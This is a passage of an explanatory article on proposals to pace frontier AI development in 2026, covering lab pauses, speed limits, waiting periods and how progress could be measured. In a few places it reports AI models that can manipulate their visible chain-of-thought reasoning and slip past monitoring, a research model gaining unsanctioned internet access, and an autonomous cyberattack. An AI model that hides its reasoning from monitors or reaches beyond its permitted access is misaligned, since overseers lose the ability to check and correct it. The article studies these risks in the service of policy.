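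The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, said he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The letter therefore didn't choose a pace for AI progress. Its signatories wanted to be able to choose one later, which is the option value described earlier.

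They argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. A company that did so could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Experts told Nolan that the labs therefore wanted neutral rules that applied to everyone at once, with some way to verify that the others were slowing down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. But in the middle range of Grace's game, each company would hold off if it trusted the others to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seemed to have a similar idea in mind when he signed, because he wanted labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

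### OpenAI pauses alone

Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety. The pause covered only some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules" (Axios, August 2026) described it as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

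OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models, and lasted until October 1. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

These pauses are evidence against the strict claim that no company can slow down alone. But each lasted about two weeks or less, while the 2023 letter had asked for six months, and nobody knows whether a company would pause alone for long enough to lose its position. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a possible model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Brundage's tripwires would work similarly, but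 companies would agree on the conditions beforehand, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

### Slower, but without stopping

Between the two pauses, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common across the industry until companies had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make such standards mandatory, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

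He worried about monitoring because OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything out, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. If developers can no longer see why a model behaves well, they have less reason to trust a stronger one.

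He thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI, and perhaps to protect people from engineered diseases. OpenAI was also steering its research toward automated AI research, because he thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier. On the day his essay appeared, the company reported that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That figure measures how much work the agents did, but research may have sped up by much less.

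Pachocki favored slowing down, one of Brundage's three options, for as long as safety work lags behind. This resembles what Brundage had proposed, but neither Pachocki's essay nor the July letter mentions Brundage, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced either one.

On September 14, Altman welcomed a federal law but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). Amodei had asked for the exemption because companies that agree with competitors to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. Two weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so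 its current documents may fall well short of what other dangerous industries require.

Altman still expected AI to progress rapidly. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that it should just be "slower than it otherwise could be". The baseline is the speed of progress without any restraint. If automated research would otherwise triple the speed of progress, a company that only doubled it would be pacing in Altman's sense, even though AI would be advancing faster than before.

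Amodei's plan was more detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behavior from the weak models available then, a point similar to one Belrose had made. But he thought current models were excellent to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which would also help the kind of auditing Brundage was promoting. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

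In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would also limit speed. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wanted most federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

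### How much time a waiting period buys

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company might extend that period over time.

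Researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait delays them by 10 days, because they could have done the same work in 50 days with the new model. If the new model would double their speed, the wait delays them by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as each new model brings a larger speedup. This fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

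*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted. Lifland, a member of the project, reached broadly similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. These estimates all depend on the project's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

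Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day promise so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was closer to the truth. He assumed that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay progress by only 84 days.

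### A pause first, then negotiations

In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and reveal almost everything except their model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to people who probably would not listen. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with domestic regulation might be better.

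By December, Lifland wanted to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without falling behind. This is the most restrictive version of "slower", but the pause is meant to lead to an agreement under which AI development would continue.

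Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China. A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead, and the same limit applies to the joint project Brundage proposed. To gain Amodei's year or two, the United States would need a lead that long, export controls that slowed China down, or Chinese agreement.

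Amodei put more weight on export controls, and Lifland put more on an agreement with China. A pause before negotiations might persuade Chinese leaders, but it would also reduce the US lead that gives them a reason to bargain. Amodei's approach keeps more of that lead but leaves less time for safety research. By then, Washington and Beijing had at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much easier commitment than slowing AI development.

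### Doubts about the letter

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divided the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace AI progress is a good response.

They found the evidence for the first claim suggestive but incomplete. The length of software tasks that AI models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But a shortage of computing power or data could still slow progress, and Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

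Fist and Khan warned that AI could advance quickly in areas where attackers have the advantage. Developers can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before releasing it, but there is no comparable way to patch people against a new virus. Faster progress could also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, which would give the company more power.

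They thought the merits of pacing depended on how governments did it. They proposed restricting only the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and moving the computing power and talent into safety work and practical uses of AI. Progress could then slow in one area and speed up in others, which Brundage's three options do not capture. They worried that without preparation, a frightened public would demand crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. They also recommended extending the American lead. A reader objected that this could mean continuing the research that pacing was supposed to restrain, and the post does not resolve this conflict.

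Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, criticized the letter for the opposite reason. In comments that Mowshowitz quoted, he complained that it described a technology that might wipe out humanity as though it just needed more security and oversight. Mowshowitz replied that the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. That vagueness helps explain why people who disagree about what to do next all signed.

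Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his company's chief scientist had signed the letter. If AI is already speeding up its own development, leaving companies alone means faster progress, even though his position may look closest to "stay the same" among the three options.

### Measuring the speed

Whoever sets a speed limit has to specify what it measures. Otherwise each company can pick the measure that makes it look slow, and an inspector cannot prove that anyone has broken the limit. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one commenter on the letter who admitted having no idea how to measure a speed limit.

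The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees and analyzed an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

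When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. If a law limited progress to 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's compliance would depend on which estimate was used. Returning to the earlier rate, which is one meaning of "stay the same", would require cutting the current speed by about 47% if the true figure is 1.9, or about 29% if it is 1.4.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. A regulator could see such evidence in private, but the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

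Tripwires have the same problem. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement may also become harder as models improve.

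Anthropic has suggested tracking what drives the speed of AI progress. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Pachocki preferred to measure the models themselves. In November he proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that they not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

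Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before further training. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. The average over a long text is the loss *L*, and *e*<sup>*L*</sup> is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lowering the perplexity to 8 reduces the loss from about 2.30 to 2.08. To compare losses, companies would have to test their models on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

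In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and supported working on shared measures. He also warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models much better at AI research.

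Limiting the computing power of each training run, as the Future of Life Institute had suggested in 2023, would miss even more. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that outsiders usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This gives some support to Lifland's preferred approach of capping the computing power that companies devote to research. Inspectors could enforce such a cap without judging a model's capability, but they would need to distinguish chips running experiments from chips serving customers.
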